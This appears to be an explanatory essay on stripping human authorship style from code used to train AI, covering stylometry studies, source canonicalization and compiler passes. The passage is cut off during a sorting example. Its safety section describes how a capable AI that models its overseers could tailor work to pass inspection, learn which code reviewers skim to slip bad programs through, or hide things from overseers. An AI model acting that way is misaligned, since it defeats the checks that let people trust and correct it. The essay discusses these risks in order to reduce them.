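# Removing human authorship style from code used to train AI: syntax trees, compiler representations and machine code

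## Human style in code and the case for training without it

Computer programs carry traces of the people who write them. Two programmers solving the same problem will indent differently, pick different names and divide the work into different functions. A program's purpose is also a trace, since somebody wanted it done. AI models that learn to write software from very large collections of such code learn these traces too. Removing human authorship style means processing the code before training so that fewer traces remain.

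There are two broad ways to remove human style from code. Canonicalization rewrites programs that differ only in inessential ways into one standard form. Compilation translates source code, the text people write, into instructions for a processor, and the model then trains on those instructions.

People want to remove authorship style from code for different reasons. A programmer who publishes anonymously may fear being identified from their code. More broadly, some AI safety researchers want very capable technical systems that learn little about people.

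### One function, from text to bytes

Here is a short function in the language C. It works out a bus fare from a passenger's age and the full price.

```c
// little ones ride free
int fare(int age, int full) {
    if (age < 5) return 0;
    if (age >= 65) return full / 2;
    return full;
}
```

In this form, the function is plain text containing everything the programmer typed, including the comment, the four-space indent and the brace at the end of the line.

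A compiler starts by cutting the text into tokens, the smallest units that mean something in the language. The line about small children yields nine: `if`, `(`, `age`, `<`, `5`, `)`, `return`, `0` and `;`. The compiler normally discards spacing and comments at this step.

The compiler then arranges the tokens by the rules of the grammar. A concrete syntax tree (CST) is a parse tree that keeps every token of the source text, including punctuation. An abstract syntax tree (AST) is a tree of the program's grammatical structure alone, without spacing, comments or punctuation. For the bus fare it looks roughly like this:

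```
Function fare (age, full)
├─ If
│  ├─ Less-than: age, 5
│  └─ Return: 0
├─ If
│  ├─ At-least: age, 65
│  └─ Return
│     └─ Divide: full, 2
└─ Return: full
```

The names are still there, and so is the programmer's style of control flow. This programmer returns early twice, where another would have written a single if-else chain.

The compiler turns the tree into an intermediate representation (IR), the language it uses internally between source code and machine code. The usual example is LLVM IR, from a widely used open-source compiler toolkit. In LLVM IR, the test for small children typically becomes `icmp slt i32 %0, 5`, a comparison of two 32-bit whole numbers, and `age` becomes `%0`. With optimization on, LLVM also rewrites "at least 65" as "greater than 64", so both versions produce the same line.

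Assembly represents processor instructions as readable mnemonics. On an ordinary Intel or AMD chip, the test might read `cmp edi, 5`. Machine code is the same instructions as bytes, here `83 ff 05`, where the last byte is still the age of five that the test uses. A binary is the whole compiled file, which contains machine code, data and metadata. The metadata often includes the name `fare` unless someone has deleted it.

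### How code gives its author away

Authorship attribution, also called code stylometry, uses the features of a piece of code to predict who wrote it. The analyst collects samples from each candidate, turns every file into a long list of numbers, trains a classifier on the lists and then gives it the anonymous file. Being identified can put a programmer in serious danger. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) mentions an Iranian programmer who was sentenced to death in 2012 over photo-sharing software that had ended up on pornographic websites.

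Caliskan-Islam and colleagues sort the numbers into three classes. Layout features describe the look of the page, such as the share of tabs, spaces and blank lines, or whether an opening brace gets its own line. Lexical features cover which names and keywords a programmer uses and how often, along with simple statistics such as the number of comments or the average line length. Syntactic features mostly come from the AST, and include how deeply a programmer nests constructs and which kinds of node sit directly beneath which. In the bus fare code, an If sits directly above a Return twice, a pair that would not appear if the programmer had packed the whole rule into one expression. These pairs of connected nodes separated programmers better than any other feature, and in most cases they did about as well alone as the full set.

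Princeton CITP's *Anonymous programmers can be identified by analyzing coding style* (2015) compares a program's abstract syntax tree (AST) to the parse tree of a sentence. Prose writers have favourite constructions that they use whatever the topic, and programmers seem to have them too, which would explain why the tree can identify who wrote the code. Changing the layout or comments doesn't alter the syntactic features.

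The researchers began with about 120,000 features and kept the 928 that mattered most. Of these, 44% were syntactic, 1% were layout and the rest were lexical. Layout's share is small because the paper defines only six layout features, and 1% of 928 means that nearly all of them were kept. Layout is therefore informative, but a tool that only tidies formatting leaves an analyst with almost all of the features that worked.

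With the full set, the classifier picked the right author out of 1,600 more than nine times in ten. The code came from Google Code Jam, a programming contest in which everyone solves the same small tasks alone. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026) reviews 47 studies from 2012 to 2025, 25 of which used the same contest. Much of what researchers know about coding style therefore comes from people writing alone under time pressure, without a house style or a colleague's edits.

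Horváth and colleagues also list features they call semantic, such as the choice of algorithm or data structure, which lie deeper than the syntax tree. Reformatting and renaming don't change these. Six of the studies added behavioural signals, such as typing rhythm or edit history, which people assembling a training corpus can leave out by not collecting them.

Compilation changes code more than tidying does, because it discards variable names and may rearrange the program's structure. But *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015) found enough style left in executable files to identify their programmers.

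### Why a system that knows people might be riskier

All of this concerns privacy. The safety argument began separately, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. A human model here is whatever an AI system has learned that lets it predict or represent people's thoughts, preferences or behaviour. Almost every plan for safe AI at the time relied on such models, because the system was meant to learn what people want from what they say, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant asked researchers to put more work into systems that don't use human models. The essay is about artificial general intelligence and doesn't discuss training on code, but its argument carries over easily enough.

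Its main part is about checking a system's work. Suppose a system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system has a lot of information about transport and none about the inspectors, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it also has information about what inspectors like, it may have optimized the design partly to look good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which raises the score but makes it a less informative measure for the examiner.

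Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and inspectors approve nine in ten good designs and one in ten bad ones. Then 90% of the approved designs are good. If the system learns what inspectors overlook, so that six in ten bad designs get through, only 60% of the approved designs are good, even though the inspectors are as careful as before and the system is no worse at transport. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the general problem in terms of mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. The more information a system's outputs share with the judgement that checks them, the less independent the check is.

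Code review is one such check. A model that had learned which lines reviewers skim would be better able to get a bad program past them.

The other main worry is about mistakes in building the system. Kumar and Garrabrant consider what happens if a programmer accidentally flips a sign, so that the system pursues the opposite of its goal. The result would be a nuisance if the goal was to solve puzzles, but possibly horrific if it was to satisfy human preferences. A good psychological model of its overseers would also make a system better at hiding things from them. And a system that accurately encodes what people value becomes a target for anyone who wants to extort something from it. Kumar and Garrabrant add two concerns that are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts agents might develop agent-like parts, although they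 think the extra risk from the second is small.

No experiments support these arguments, and Kumar and Garrabrant say they are not meant to be decisive. They also admit that a system's ignorance of people does not fully protect the check. If developers keep rejecting flawed designs and adjusting the system until something passes, they are selecting for whatever passes. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges. That seems right if developers repeat the process a few times, but it is less obvious if they repeat it thousands of times.

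### Why such models are hard to avoid

Much of the essay is about the difficulties of doing without human models. Explicit instructions tend to leave out things people care about. A system with a human model can fill those gaps, but a system without one needs tasks that people have already specified completely. Imitating human thinking may also be the best way to get good performance, in which case developers who avoid it would fall behind.

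Information about people can also leak in through the task itself. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a transit system is for people, so a problem about one can hardly be stated without describing them, and that even abstract puzzles hold some information about whoever designed them. They guess that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to form human models than one trained on human text and video. Code falls somewhere between these kinds of training data, because its precise meaning doesn't depend on psychology but people wrote it for other people to use.

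*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a long conversation in which Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, replies to this argument. Shah also summarizes the conversation in the comments. He grants that a system that never learned much about people is further from manipulating them. But keeping it from learning about people would mean giving up one of the better protections against bad reasoning, which is for people to inspect the reasoning and correct it. A system that learns from such corrections also learns about the people who make them.

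Garrabrant agreed with the mechanism and had raised it in the conversation before Shah adopted it. When people grade only the answers to physics questions, the grades need contain very little information about the graders, but grades for the thinking as well are full of human judgement. Shah guessed that grading the thinking might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, though the number was openly made up. It would make little difference in a marketing system, because the task is already about people. A developer who stripped every human trace from a code corpus and trained a model on it could therefore put the traces back by having engineers rate the model's reasoning.

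Garrabrant's answer was that people inspecting a system's internals might one day be able to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people. Garrabrant was much less hopeful that they could tell whether a system was modelling its overseers to help them or to manipulate them. Overseers might therefore be able to enforce a ban on modelling people at all, even if they could not enforce a ban on misusing such models. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and thought the risk would grow with scale, since a far more capable system that sought resources would benefit from learning about people and could do so quickly.

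Shah and Garrabrant both thought it unlikely that anyone would get what is needed from AI that knows only science and engineering, though Shah favoured a milder version of the idea, steering AI towards engineering and away from sales. They disagreed about what to do instead. Shah believed that overseen systems would probably turn out well and that effort should go into them, while Garrabrant trusted no existing plan and wanted to keep several open.

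More than forty later posts and comments link to *Thoughts on Human Models*, most from 2019 to 2022 and the latest from May 2024. Of these, *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (June 2021) comes closest to treating a system's ignorance of humans as something to engineer. The links show that people read *Thoughts on Human Models*, but not that anyone trained a system this way.

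### Author, group and people in general

A treated corpus can succeed or fail at three separate things.

Hiding the author means that nobody can tell which person wrote a program. Attribution tests measure this directly.

Hiding the group means that nobody can tell what kind of person wrote the code, such as whether they were a beginner or an expert, how they were trained, or which country they came from. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that skilled programmers were easier to identify than less skilled ones, which suggests that skill itself leaves detectable traces in code. Group traits can remain after individual ones are gone. If everyone who took a course writes loops the same way, a classifier may be able to identify the course even if it can't tell the students apart.

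The safety argument requires hiding people in general, so that a model cannot learn from the corpus what human beings are like. Hiding individual authors may not help achieve this.

If a thousand programmers each wrote the bus fare code in their own style, and a treatment turned all thousand versions into identical bytes, an analyst could only guess who wrote a given copy, with a one in a thousand chance of being right. The treatment would anonymize the code perfectly. But every copy would still charge nothing below age 5 and half price above 64, numbers chosen because small children travel with their parents and because people retire.

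A model would learn little from one such function without its names, since 5 and 64 could just as easily be temperatures. But in a large corpus the same thresholds recur near code that handles birth dates, pensions and school places, and a model that is good at finding regularities could well connect them.

Attribution tests rely on differences between programmers, so they cannot detect traits that every programmer shares. But a model of humans consists largely of what people have in common. Canonicalization may even make shared traits easier to learn, because it removes individual variation.

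### Human style at second hand

A growing share of new code has no human author in the ordinary sense. According to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026), GitHub, the largest host of code, reported that AI agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) in September 2026, up from 17% in March. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese summary of GitHub's annual report, says the company detected AI involvement in about 40 to 44% of merged pull requests for TypeScript, Python and Rust, and in about 21 to 34% for Java, C# and C++. Developers normally compile Rust and C++ to machine code, so even a corpus meant for compilation would mix human and AI-generated code.

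None of these figures measures the share of all new code that AI writes. A person may rewrite a pull request that an agent started, or start one and let a model fill it in. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the 75% figure covers only Google and that the industry-wide share has not been measured. A corpus covering many years would still contain far more human work than the latest months suggest.

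The models that write this code learned from human code, and they pass on its conventions, such as common names, common ways to split up a task, and the usual age for a half-price ticket. They probably weaken individual style, since thousands of developers now submit code written in the style of a few models. A recent corpus may therefore reveal less about individual authors on an attribution test, even before anyone has tried to remove their style, while still containing about as much information about people in general.

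## Standardizing source code: formatting, names and syntax trees

To standardize source code, a tool deletes the comments, runs a formatter with fixed settings, renames variables and functions by position, parses the code into an abstract syntax tree (AST), and rewrites equivalent constructs in a single form. The result is still source code that compiles and runs, and a person can read it with some effort.

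### The procedure, step by step

The first step is to delete comments, which can hold anything, including the programmer's name. Deleting them doesn't change what a C program does. Python programmers often describe a function in a docstring, a piece of text at the top of the function. The parser keeps docstrings in the tree because a program can read them while it runs, so the tool has to remove them separately, along with type hints, which are optional notes about what kind of value a variable holds. These steps don't change string literals, the pieces of text that a program uses or prints. A message such as "Children under five must travel with an adult" contains as much information about people in a string as in a comment, but deleting the string would change what the program prints.

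The second step is to run a formatter, commonly Black for Python or clang-format for C. Both standardize indentation, spacing and line breaks, and Black also standardizes quotation marks. Some of the programmer's layout survives. Black shortens long runs of blank lines but keeps a single blank line inside a function, so you can still see how the programmer grouped the lines.

Next the tool replaces the programmer's names. The first variable it finds becomes `v0`, the second `v1`, and so on. It must keep C library names such as `printf`, and it can rename a function that other files call only if it changes those files too. The numbers themselves carry a little information, because they follow the order in which the programmer introduced the variables.

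The fourth step is to parse the code into an AST and print it again from the tree. The layout then depends only on the tree, which removes the blank lines that Black left in place. What else is removed depends on the parser. Python's own parser drops unneeded parentheses, while Clang, a widely used C compiler, records them. Both trees keep the library calls, strings, data types and division into functions.

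The last step rewrites equivalent constructs. `total += 5` and `total = total + 5` do the same thing, as do many `for` and `while` loops, and the tool picks one form of each. This step changes the shape of the tree and is the easiest to get wrong. A rule that is safe in one language may break programs in another. In C, `continue` skips to the next round of a loop. A `for` loop still increments its counter, but in a carelessly converted `while` loop, `continue` skips the line that increments it, and the program can run forever. In Python, `a += b` on a list changes the existing list, whereas `a = a + b` makes a new one, so swapping them can change the contents of another variable that refers to the old list.

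In practice, a tool parses the code early, makes most of its changes on the syntax tree, and numbers the names last, because the other changes can alter the order in which names appear.

Here is a function that adds up the bus fares for a family:

```c
// add up the fares for one family
int familyTotal(int *ages, int n, int full) {
    int total = 0, i;
    for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
        total += fare(ages[i], full);
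    printf("Family total: %d\n", total);
    return total;
}
```

And here it is after all five steps, with `fare` renamed to `f0`:

```c
int f1(int *v0, int v1, int v2) {
    int v3 = 0;
    int v4;
    v4 = 0;
    while (v4 < v1) {
        v3 = v3 + f0(v0[v4], v2);
        v4 = v4 + 1;
    }
    printf("Family total: %d\n", v3);
    return v3;
}
```

The comment and the names are gone, but the string "Family total" remains. The code also keeps the programmer's decisions to print the result inside the function, use whole numbers for money and work out each fare in a separate function.

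A second programmer might have used a `while` loop from the start, with `int i = 0;` above it. After standardization, their version would be one line shorter, because these rules don't separate a declaration from its first value. More rules can remove such differences one at a time, but Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022) proved in *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* that no procedure can remove all of them for every program.

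Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, applied all but the last step of this procedure to 3,084 short Python programs written by AI models. For the five models they tested, the programs passed exactly the same tests afterwards as before. The tool needed repairs first, because one version missed the names of functions defined inside other functions, and the next broke import statements inside function bodies.

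They compared pairs of programs written for the same task. Before treatment, at most 2% of the pairs were identical. Afterwards, 26 to 33% were identical for three pairings of models, and 7 to 11% for pairs that included a solution by OpenAI's GPT-5. The treated programs averaged about six to ten lines. Longer programs have more places to differ, so whole files from real projects would match far less often.

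### Formatting and minification

Balla, Gabbrielli and Zacchiroli (2024), in *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification*, measured how well formatting and minification hide who wrote a program. They collected Python solutions by 59 Google Code Jam contestants, ten files each, and made two altered copies of the collection, one with the formatter Black and the other with a minifier, which shrinks code by deleting spaces and shortening names. They then trained a classifier from scratch on each version to identify the programmer, ignoring comments throughout, and tested it on files it had not seen.

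The classifier uses paths through a syntax tree, each made up of two tokens and the route between them along the branches. On the original code, it identified the correct author 68% of the time from concrete syntax trees (CSTs) and 51% from abstract syntax trees (ASTs). Its accuracy with CSTs fell to 53% after formatting with Black and 50% after minification. Random guessing would be correct 1.7% of the time.

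Formatting therefore brought the CST result down to about the level of the AST result. You would expect this if a formatter standardizes most of the extra information in a CST. Spaces are not tokens, so much of the loss probably came from quotation marks, brackets and commas.

Minification also shortened the names, but it lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points more than formatting did. That is a difference of about three files, since the test set had two files per author, or 118 in all. Names may matter more than this small difference suggests, because Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that more than half of the useful features were lexical. The classifier that Balla and colleagues used takes only 200 randomly chosen paths out of roughly 7,000 in each file, so it may have missed many of the names that help identify an author.

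Other results also support treating 50% as a minimum. Balla and colleagues cite a different kind of classifier that reached 89% among 70 Python authors from the same contest, though on unminified code. They also cite an earlier study that used the same method as theirs with ASTs and got 72%, well above their 51%. They suggest that their smaller data set may explain the gap. If so, the 17-point advantage of CSTs over ASTs may not appear in other data sets.

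### Thirteen rules for C

Horlboge and colleagues tested a much more thorough treatment, with 13 rules for rewriting C code without changing what it does. One rule renames all variables, functions and structures. Another reduces the number of data types, which is safe only for a particular kind of machine, because a `long` is the same size as an `int` on some computers and larger on others. Other rules expand compound assignments, turn `switch` statements into chains of `if` and `else`, merge nested conditions, put braces around every body and split combined declarations. None of the 13 rules converts loops.

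One rule deals with early returns. If a branch ends in `return`, the tool moves the code that follows into an `else`. The bus fare function would then look the same as its if-else version.

The test data came from 30 authors who each solved the same eight Code Jam tasks. The researchers trained two classifiers on seven of the tasks and tested whether they could identify who wrote each solution to the eighth. One used the method of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The other was a neural network that takes only the tokens as input. Before any test, the researchers deleted the comments and ran clang-format on all the code, so even the "untreated" code had been through the first two steps. On that code, the random forest identified the right author 69% of the time and the network 75%.

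Horlboge and colleagues then ran two kinds of test on treated code. In the static test, the classifier had been trained only on untreated code. In the adaptive test, it had also been trained on treated code. The table shows the percentage of files that each classifier attributed to the right author. Guessing would give 3%.

| Treatment | Random forest, static | Random forest, adaptive | Neural network, static | Neural network, adaptive |
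|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond formatting | 69 | – | 75 | – |
| The 13 rules | 20 | 53 | 15 | 53 |
| Imitation of another author | 12 | 69 | 5 | 56 |
| Stunnix (obfuscator) | 37 | 63 | 39 | 50 |
| Tigress (obfuscator) | 3 | 25 | 3 | 12 |

The 13 rules lower the random forest's score from 69% to 20% in the static test, but only to 53% once it has trained on treated code.

Retraining recovers so much accuracy because the classifier does worse in the static test for two reasons. Standardization removes some information about the author, but it also produces code unlike any the classifier was trained on. The classifier still relies on habits that no longer appear, such as a fondness for `+=`, and it was not trained on code in which every variable has a number. Retraining lets it use the habits that standardization didn't hide.

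The rules treat every author the same way, so a retrained classifier can still use any differences they don't remove. When Horlboge and colleagues traced the classifier's decisions back to specific lines, four kinds of clue kept recurring: string literals, the `#include` lines that load libraries, calls to library functions, and the overall structure of the program. These are largely the features that the five-step procedure leaves unchanged.

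The Tigress results show that a static score can mean little. Both classifiers identified the author of exactly one file in thirty in every round, the same score a classifier would get if it gave the same author's name every time. After retraining, the random forest identified the author correctly one time in four from the same kind of code.

The 53% figure for the 13 rules is an average over original and treated code. In that adaptive test, Horlboge and colleagues mixed the two in both the training data and the test data, reasoning that an attacker might not notice that someone had normalized the code. If the random forest still recognized the originals 69% of the time, it must have recognized only about 38% of the treated files. However, a classifier trained on treated code alone might have done better on it. The Python experiment is easier to interpret because Balla and colleagues trained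 and tested each classifier on a single version of the code.

The adaptive figures matter most when preparing a training corpus, because an AI model that learns from treated code is like a retrained classifier. The model also has far more code to learn from than seven files per author.

### What obfuscators add

An obfuscator rewrites a program to make it hard for people to understand, usually to protect trade secrets. Hiding the author is a different goal, but obfuscators show how much of an author's style can be removed when the code doesn't have to stay readable.

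Stunnix scrambles names and encodes numbers and strings but leaves the code's structure unchanged. It always encodes a given string the same way, so a classifier can match the encoded string without decoding it. After retraining on Stunnix output, the random forest was still right 63% of the time, six points below its original accuracy.

Tigress goes much further. It merges functions, inserts random ones, and translates code into instructions for an invented machine, adding an interpreter to run them. It builds strings at run time and calls library functions by their address in memory. But it still leaves traces, such as an empty function for each hidden string, which lets a classifier count the strings. When it hides a library call, it also copies the function's declaration, sometimes including the parameter name. The functions `abs` and `close` both take one integer and return an integer,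 but the copied parameter name is `__x` for `abs` and `filedes` for `close`, so they are easy to tell apart.

Horlboge and colleagues removed these traces one by one, checking the classifiers after each round. They padded the strings to a minimum length, included every standard header in every program, and added at least one call to every library function that anyone in the data set had used. After retraining, the classifiers' accuracy fell to 7% for the random forest and 6% for the network, close to guessing. They warn against treating this as a general solution, because they could see the classifiers they were trying to beat. It would also make strange training data, since much of each file would be decoys that a model would have to learn to ignore.

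Imitating another programmer's style was the least effective method against a classifier that adapts. The random forest's accuracy returned to 69%, the same as on untreated code.

### Rewriting by a language model

A language model asked to rewrite each file in one house style can change things that fixed rules cannot, such as the choice of algorithm or the way a program is divided into functions. However, nothing guarantees that the new program does what the old one did.

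Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite ten samples of Java code to hide their origin. They used four kinds of instruction, each given both as a single request and as a series of steps, which produced 160 rewrites. Some prompts asked for a different style, and others asked the model to translate the code into C++ and back. A rewrite succeeded if a random forest classifier no longer identified where the code came from. GPT-3.5 succeeded 24% of the time and GPT-4 29%. Translation into C++ and back worked best, at 35%.

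Pordanesh and Tan compiled and tested 80 of the rewrites, and 46 passed. Most of the rest failed to compile, often because the model had renamed a class or function that other code relied on. Only 8 of the 80 both worked and fooled the classifier.

These numbers are a poor guide to what is possible now. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones would surely break fewer programs. The classifier also predicted the code's repository rather than its author, so it could have relied on conventions shared across a project. The test was static, and retraining the classifier on the rewrites would probably have lowered the success rates further.

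Developers already rewrite code on a very large scale for another reason, to make better training data. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, Tajima and colleagues, 2025) describes SwallowCode, a corpus of 16.1 billion tokens of Python (a token is a fragment of text that a language model reads as one unit). The researchers started with public code and discarded files that did not parse or scored badly with an automatic style checker. Then Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, rewrote the rest twice. The first pass applied Google's style guide for Python. The second made each file work on its own, replaced slow algorithms with faster ones, and turned trivial snippets into more instructive examples.

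Fujii and colleagues continued training a smaller Llama model on a mixture in which 16% of the data was code. The model scored 17 points higher on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, when trained with SwallowCode than with an existing corpus that had only been filtered. But the style pass lowered scores on another benchmark by about 10 points, because models trained on its output gave functions tidier names that didn't match the ones the tests called.

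SwallowCode has mixed effects on human style. It probably hides individual authors better than a formatter does, because its second pass can replace the algorithm, but Fujii and colleagues evaluated the corpus on coding benchmarks and did not test authorship attribution. However, the style pass also adds docstrings, type hints and descriptive names, which are the kind of text that the source-level procedure removes. This is a drawback for someone who wants a model to learn little about people. A different prompt could ask for numbered names and no comments, but that would reduce what a model can learn from the code.

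Any such rewriting replaces many people's styles with the single style of the rewriting model. Fujii and colleagues note that their own corpus may reflect Llama's preferred names and ways of solving problems. Those preferences are largely human conventions that the model learned from its training data, but they can still be distinctive enough to identify the model that rewrote the code. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier classifier that identifies which language model paraphrased a piece of human code, and that did best on rewrites by ChatGPT.

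### Code that AI models wrote

Code that an AI model wrote is easy to trace to that model, and the usual cleaning steps don't make it much harder to trace.

Bisztray and colleagues collected 32,000 C programs from eight language models. With comments left in, their best classifier identified which of five models had written a program 95.4% of the time. When they removed the comments and retrained a simpler classifier, its accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.5% among five models, and from 94.8% to 91.6% between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, two closely related OpenAI models. Comments therefore helped identify the source, but most of the signal came from the rest of the code.

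Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, built a larger collection of 91,804 programs in four languages and had four models solve the same tasks with and without comments. Their classifier learns what different models' solutions to the same task have in common, subtracts it, and uses what remains to identify the model. Barkhordar and Thapa report that it scored about 93% on the code without comments, on a measure that combines the share of a model's programs it finds with how often its answers are right.

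Minification removes little more of an author's style. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, had 20 models write server programs, then used a tool to shorten the names and retrained their classifier on the result. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.0% among five OpenAI models, and only from 86.0% to 83.6% among all 20. Each model had written ten versions of every program, so a classifier could have memorized how a model handles a particular task. But one of the classifiers lost only one or two points of accuracy on 500 unminified programs for new tasks.

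Barkhordar and Thapa's full normalization affects some models more than others. They trained a classifier to decide which of two models had written each of two solutions to the same task. On the original code, it was right 74 to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models, compared with 50% for guessing. After normalization, it was right 93 to 96% of the time when one of the two was GPT-5, but only 58 to 83% for the other pairs. GPT-5 tends to write longer programs, even without documentation. In one example, it first handles an empty list as a separate case, and the extra lines remain after normalization.

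These tests are easier than identifying a person. Tihanyi and colleagues had 2,500 programs from each model, whereas Balla and colleagues had six training files from each programmer. But the tests help show what survives standardization. Tihanyi and colleagues compared pairs of programs by their dataflow, meaning which values a program uses to compute which others. Renaming a variable or reformatting a line doesn't change the dataflow. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical similarity was 0.40 for two programs by the same model and 0.19 for programs by different models.

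## Compiling the corpus to intermediate representation or machine code

A compiler already contains many of the rewriting rules that a source-level tool needs. Compiler developers wrote those rules to make programs faster or smaller, and standardized code because an optimization is easier to write if it only has to handle one kind of loop. LLVM's slides *ScalarEvolution and Loop Optimization* (2009) give this reason for canonicalizing loops. A compiler therefore removes style only where doing so helps optimization.

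The front end of a compiler parses the source code and produces IR. A series of passes, each doing one job, then rewrites the IR, and the back end turns the result into instructions for a particular processor.

### What each step erases

The front end splits every function into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with no jumps into or out of the middle, and connects the blocks with jumps. Keywords such as `for` and `while` disappear. LLVM's slides show that a `for` loop usually becomes an endless loop that starts by testing the counter and exits when the counter reaches the limit. A `while` loop with the same counter produces much the same blocks, so the programmer's choice between the two is lost.

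Before optimization, each variable has its own place in memory, which the program reads or writes whenever it uses the variable. A pass called mem2reg converts this to static single assignment (SSA) form, in which each value is assigned once and never changes. Where two paths through the program meet, a phi instruction selects the value from whichever path ran. In SSA form, `return full / 2;` is the same as code that stores the half fare in a variable before returning it. SSA form also hides whether a programmer reused a single variable, such as `temp`, for several purposes.

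Constant folding does arithmetic at compile time, so `24 * 60 * 60` and `86400` become the same number. LLVM's overview of its passes describes instcombine, which simplifies algebraic expressions. It moves constants to the right-hand side, which removes the difference between `5 > age` and `age < 5`, and it turns both `x + x` and `x * 2` into a bit shift.

Dead code removal deletes calculations whose results the program never uses, including those left over from forgotten variables and old debugging. Global value numbering finds expressions that must have the same value and computes them only once, so it no longer matters whether the programmer saved `ages[i]` in a variable or wrote it out each time. If the program might have changed the array in between, the compiler has to read it again, and the two versions still compile differently.

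Inlining replaces a call with the body of the called function, which removes part of the programmer's division of the work into functions. In the family bus fare example, the call to `fare` would disappear and its two age tests would move into the loop. But compilers usually don't inline large functions, and they keep a separate copy of any function that another file might call.

Loop canonicalization gives each loop a single entry point and a single jump back to the start, and simplifies its counter. In an example from LLVM's overview, a loop counts up from 7 while the square of the counter is below 1,000. The loop runs 25 times, so the pass makes it count from 0 to 25 instead. The overview isn't updated often, so current versions may differ in detail. In *Going loopy*, Godbolt (2025) compiled several styles of C++ loop and a version that used a standard library algorithm, and got identical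 code. Another pass turns some recursive functions, which call themselves, into loops. *Chasing your tail* shows this for the classic recursive method of finding a greatest common divisor.

During register allocation, the compiler's back end assigns values to registers, the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on. A processor has only a few registers, so the compiler reuses each one when its old value is no longer needed. This removes most of the remaining evidence of how many variables the programmer declared and in what order. In unoptimized machine code, each variable still has its own slot in memory.

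### Two ways to add and two ways to sort

Both of these C functions add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The word `unsigned` means that a number can't be negative.

```c
int sumLoop(int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++)
        total += i;
    return total;
}

unsigned sumRec(unsigned n) {
    if (n == 0) return 0;
    return n + sumRec(n - 1);
}
```

LLVM analyzes the loop with scalar evolution, which describes each variable by its starting value and the amount each iteration adds. Here `i` starts at 0 and grows by 1, while `total` starts at 0 and grows by `i`. After k iterations, `total` is 0 + 1 + … + (k − 1), or k(k − 1)/2. The loop runs n + 1 times, so the final value of `total` is n(n + 1)/2, which LLVM can compute directly and then delete the loop.

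The recursive function needs an extra step, because it still has an addition to do after each call returns. The order of the additions doesn't matter, so LLVM can keep a running total instead:

```c
acc = 0;
while (n != 0) {
    acc = acc + n;
    n = n - 1;
}
```

This loop counts down. After k rounds, `acc` is nk − k(k − 1)/2. The loop runs n times, so `acc` ends at n² − n(n − 1)/2, which also simplifies to n(n + 1)/2.

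Published compiler output is consistent with this. In *When compilers surprise you* (2025), Godbolt used Clang, which is built on LLVM, to compile a loop that adds the numbers below a limit v. The compiled code has no loop. It multiplies v − 1 by v − 2, halves the product and adds v − 1, which equals v(v − 1)/2, the formula above with v = n + 1. A post in the Rust forum thread *Why does Iterator::fold sometimes optimize to a closed-form formula* reports that Clang does the same with the `i <= n` version. For the recursive function, Ward used an LLVM-based compiler for the language D in *An award is due to LDC for sunning code generation* (2020) and also got code with no loop.

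But Ward's output contained two multiplications, while Godbolt's had one. The likely reason is that the countdown formula has an extra product, nk, which LLVM did not simplify away. The two functions therefore reduce to equivalent formulas but not identical code, and a classifier could still learn to tell them apart. Simpler functions can compile to identical code. In *You can't fool the optimiser* (2025), Godbolt compiled four odd ways of adding two numbers, one with a loop and one with recursion, and all four became a single addition.

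Whether this works depends on small details. In the Rust thread, a `while` loop with the test `i < n` becomes a formula, but the same loop with `i <= n` doesn't, probably because `i <= n` is always true when `n` is the largest number the type can hold, so the loop would never end. The rules of C let a compiler assume that an `int` counter never runs past its maximum, so Clang can ignore this case. The choice between `<` and `<=` therefore survives in Rust but disappears in C. In a thread on LLVM's forum, *How to optimize conditional recusive functions?*, a user found that Clang removed the loop from one recursive function but not from a close variant, and traced the problem to the order of the compiler's passes.

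The result also depends on the compiler. GCC, the other major open-source compiler, kept a loop in both Godbolt's test and Ward's. The loop in Godbolt's test added two numbers per round. *Sum should optimize to closed form*, a bug report from 2023, is a request to add the missing optimization.

Sorting routines differ more deeply. These two both put a list in order:

```c
void insertionSort(int *a, int n) {
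    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        for (int j = i; j > 0 && a[j-1] > a[j]; j--)
            swap(&a[j-1], &a[j]);
}

void selectionSort(int *a, int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n - 1; i++) {
        int m = i;
        for (int j = i + 1; j < n; j++)
            if (a[j] < a[m]) m = j;
        swap(&a[i], &a[m]);
    }
}
```

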